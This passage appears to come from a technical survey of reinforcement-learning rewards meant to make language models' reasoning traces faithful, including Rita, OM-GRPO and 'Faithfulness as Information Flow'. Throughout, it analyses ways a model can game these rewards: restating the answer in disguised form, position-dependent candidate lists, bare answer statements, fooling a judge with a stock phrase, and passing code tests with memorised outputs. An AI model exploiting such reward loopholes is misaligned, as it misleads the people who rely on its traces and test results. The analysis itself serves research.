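When mistakes are added to the trace, a model gets a larger bonus if it leaves errors uncorrected. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" was 12%, down from 18% under outcome-only training. On countdown, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on the unseen puzzles was no lower at normal difficulty, but at the hardest setting it was 15.2%, compared with 18.8% for outcome-only training.

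A trace can raise SR without showing any working if it states the answer in another form, because the scoring deletes only exact copies of the answer. For example, if the answer is 145, the scoring does not delete "2 hours 25 minutes" from the end of the trace.

CRoS avoids the pressure towards short traces, but it rewards any text whose meaning depends on position. Suppose a trace lists 135, 140 and 154 as candidates and puts 145 last. In the original order, the scoring model gives 145 a probability of 0.95. Shuffling removes the information about which candidate came last, and the probability falls to 0.25. The score is ln 0.95 − ln 0.25, about 1.3. A sound derivation with clearly labelled steps might keep 145 at 0.90 after the shuffle and score only 0.05. Yu, Chen and colleagues do not report that their model learned to write such lists, and its share of informative steps (54%) is evidence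 against a wholesale change of that kind.

Some tests do not work as rewards. For example, if the experimenter replaces the entire trace with filler, the resulting answer is the same whichever trace the model wrote. All correct answers to a question would then get the same bonus, so GRPO could not use it to favor one trace over another.

### Rewarding traces that make the reference answer likely

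A trace can also earn reward for how probable it makes the right answer. Sun and colleagues, who measured drift between objects and boxes, built their remedy, Rita, on this idea. Write x for the image and the request, T for the trace and a₁* to a_L* for the tokens of the reference answer. The method keeps the trace, replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer, and averages the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

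R_think = (1 / L) · Σ P(a_t* | x, T, a₁* … a_{t−1}*)

Scoring the model's own answer this way would also reward confident mistakes, since a model tends to assign high probability to whatever answer its trace leads to.

R_think ignores the box the model actually drew, so a second reward combines the two:

R_cons = (IoU − 0.1) · R_think

This is positive when the box overlaps the true one by more than 0.1 and slightly negative when it misses. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the IoU, the format reward, R_think and R_cons.

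Sun and colleagues present R_cons as a penalty for a supportive trace that precedes a bad box. But at equal weights, the two new terms add up to R_think · (0.9 + IoU), which is never negative. A trace with an R_think of 0.9 gets 0.81 from them even if the box misses completely, and 1.53 if the IoU is 0.8. So R_cons raises the reward for a supportive trace when the box is good and barely lowers it when the box is bad.

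The table shows what each term contributed for the 3-billion-parameter model. Typical requests involve an object's usual purpose, such as something to sit on, and unusual ones involve another use, such as a chair to stand on while changing a bulb.

| Rewards besides format | Right object named, typical / unusual | Right object and right box, typical / unusual |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 83.7% / 71.5% | 61.4% / 54.4% |
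| IoU and R_cons | 83.1% / 70.9% | 61.2% / 54.0% |
| IoU and R_think | 85.1% / 73.7% | 62.3% / 55.6% |
| All three | 86.6% / 75.0% | 63.7% / 56.5% |

Together the new rewards added 2 to 3.5 points. They helped most with naming the object, which IoU does not score. Sun and colleagues also report a gain of 4.8 points in correct boxes over the model before GRPO, but that figure combines the effect of the rewards with that of a filter that selected training items of easy to medium difficulty, so it is weaker evidence about the rewards. On a second set of images not used in training, Rita named the intended object 1.0 point more often than a model trained with IoU and format rewards alone.

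The same quantity can serve as the main reward where no program can check an answer. Sun and colleagues count *RLPR* and *NOVER*, two methods from 2025, among those that use it this way. Both replace the checker with the model's own probability for the reference answer after its reasoning. This removes the judge model, which a stock phrase might fool, but the reward then does not depend on the answer the model gave. Where IoU is available, Rita can score both.

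The train example shows what such a reward changes. The probabilities are invented.

| Trace | Answer given | Outcome reward | Probability of 145 after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working that reaches 145 | 145 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The same working | 154 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Working that reaches 135 | 145 | 1 | 0.20 |
| No text | 145 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "The answer is 145" | 145 | 1 | 0.98 |

The trace with sound working now gets the same credit whatever digits the model writes after it, and the contradictory trace loses most of its reward. But the trace that just states the answer scores highest, because the model only has to copy it.

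Nothing in Rita's formulas prevents this. The main protection is that the model does not see the reference answer when it writes the trace, so it can state 145 only if it can already produce it. On a question that the model can solve only with working, bare statements are usually wrong and score badly, and worked traces do better on average. On a question that it can answer at once, a bare statement scores as well as any derivation, so the reward does not favor the derivation. SR's remedy, deleting the stated answer before scoring, would work here too, at least for answers with a single form. Subtracting the probability that the model gives the reference answer with no trace would remove the reward for what it already knew, but a derivation would still score no higher than a statement.

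The expected-reward formula leads to the same limit. For a one-token answer, the probability in the table is v(z), the chance of a right answer after trace z. Outcome reward estimates v(z) from a single attempt scored 0 or 1, while the likelihood reward uses v(z) directly. On average, both push the trace in the same direction, and the likelihood reward does so with less noise. It can therefore help training select among traces that already affect the answer, but it can't make the answer depend on a trace the model doesn't use.

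Averaging over tokens weakens the signal for longer answers. Suppose a box takes ten tokens, with six brackets and commas that each have a probability of 1 and four digits that each have a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.80, but the chance of writing the whole box correctly is 0.5⁴, about 6%.

### Withholding the update from the answer

Removing the answer term from the gradient of the expected reward would leave only the trace term. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Don't Peek at the Answer* with a method called OM-GRPO, which computes advantages as in GRPO but sets the update to 0 for the tokens inside the answer box.

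The aim was to train without reference answers. The reward for a response is the share of the group that gave the same answer, plus a format reward. If five of eight responses to the train question give 145, two give 135 and one gives 154, each response earns 0.625, 0.25 or 0.125 respectively, before the format reward. To make the vote more reliable, the model also reads every ordered pair of traces and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds 56 votes to the original eight.

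A popular answer gets a higher reward whether or not it is right, so ordinary voting can make common answers even more common. In runs without the mask, the model became steadily more confident in common answers and eventually gave the same answer to whole batches of different questions. Its divergence from the original model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the trace. With the mask, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data. Letting a quarter of the update reach the answer tokens was also safe, but accuracy slowly declined with half of the update and collapsed with three quarters.

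Averaged over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge, OM-GRPO came close to training on reference answers.

| Model | Reference answers | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | OM-GRPO without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 35.6% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 31.5% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 43.9% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |

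For methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint from before the collapse, which is why the differences look small.

This is good evidence that the mask stops a vote from reinforcing itself, but much weaker evidence about whether answers depend on traces, because Ye and colleagues measured accuracy and stability, not causal use. Since the mask covers only the box, a model could still learn to write a popular answer near the top of its trace and copy it, and the update would reinforce that sentence in full. They checked that the traces in a group did not become identical, but traces with different wording can all open with the same answer. Their main comparison also lacks a run that combines the mask with reference answers, so it can't show what the mask would do in ordinary RLVR, where the reward does not shift with the model's own answers.

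*Faithfulness as Information Flow* targets the route from the question to the answer more directly. It leaves the rollouts, rewards and advantages alone and changes the update in one of four ways:

- An attention mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question while the update is computed.
- A gradient mask lets them attend to the question as usual but blocks the learning signal along that route.
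- A third method lets only the positions in the trace contribute to the change in the weights.
- A fourth, called FACT, distorts the model's internal representation of the question in the direction that hurts most, and trains the model to cope with the distortion.

A drawback of the attention mask is that the model sees the question when it generates an answer but not when it learns from that answer. The gradient mask avoids this mismatch.

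The paper applied these methods to arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, to code repair where a program could pass the visible tests with a table of memorised outputs, and to ordinary mathematics with wrong hints added only at test time. It reports that traces revealed shortcuts and reward hacking more clearly, and that in some settings the models followed wrong hints less often. It mainly measures dependence by how much of the gradient reaches the question and how much reaches the trace. Most of the four methods manipulate gradients, so the changes in behaviour are more independent evidence than these measures.
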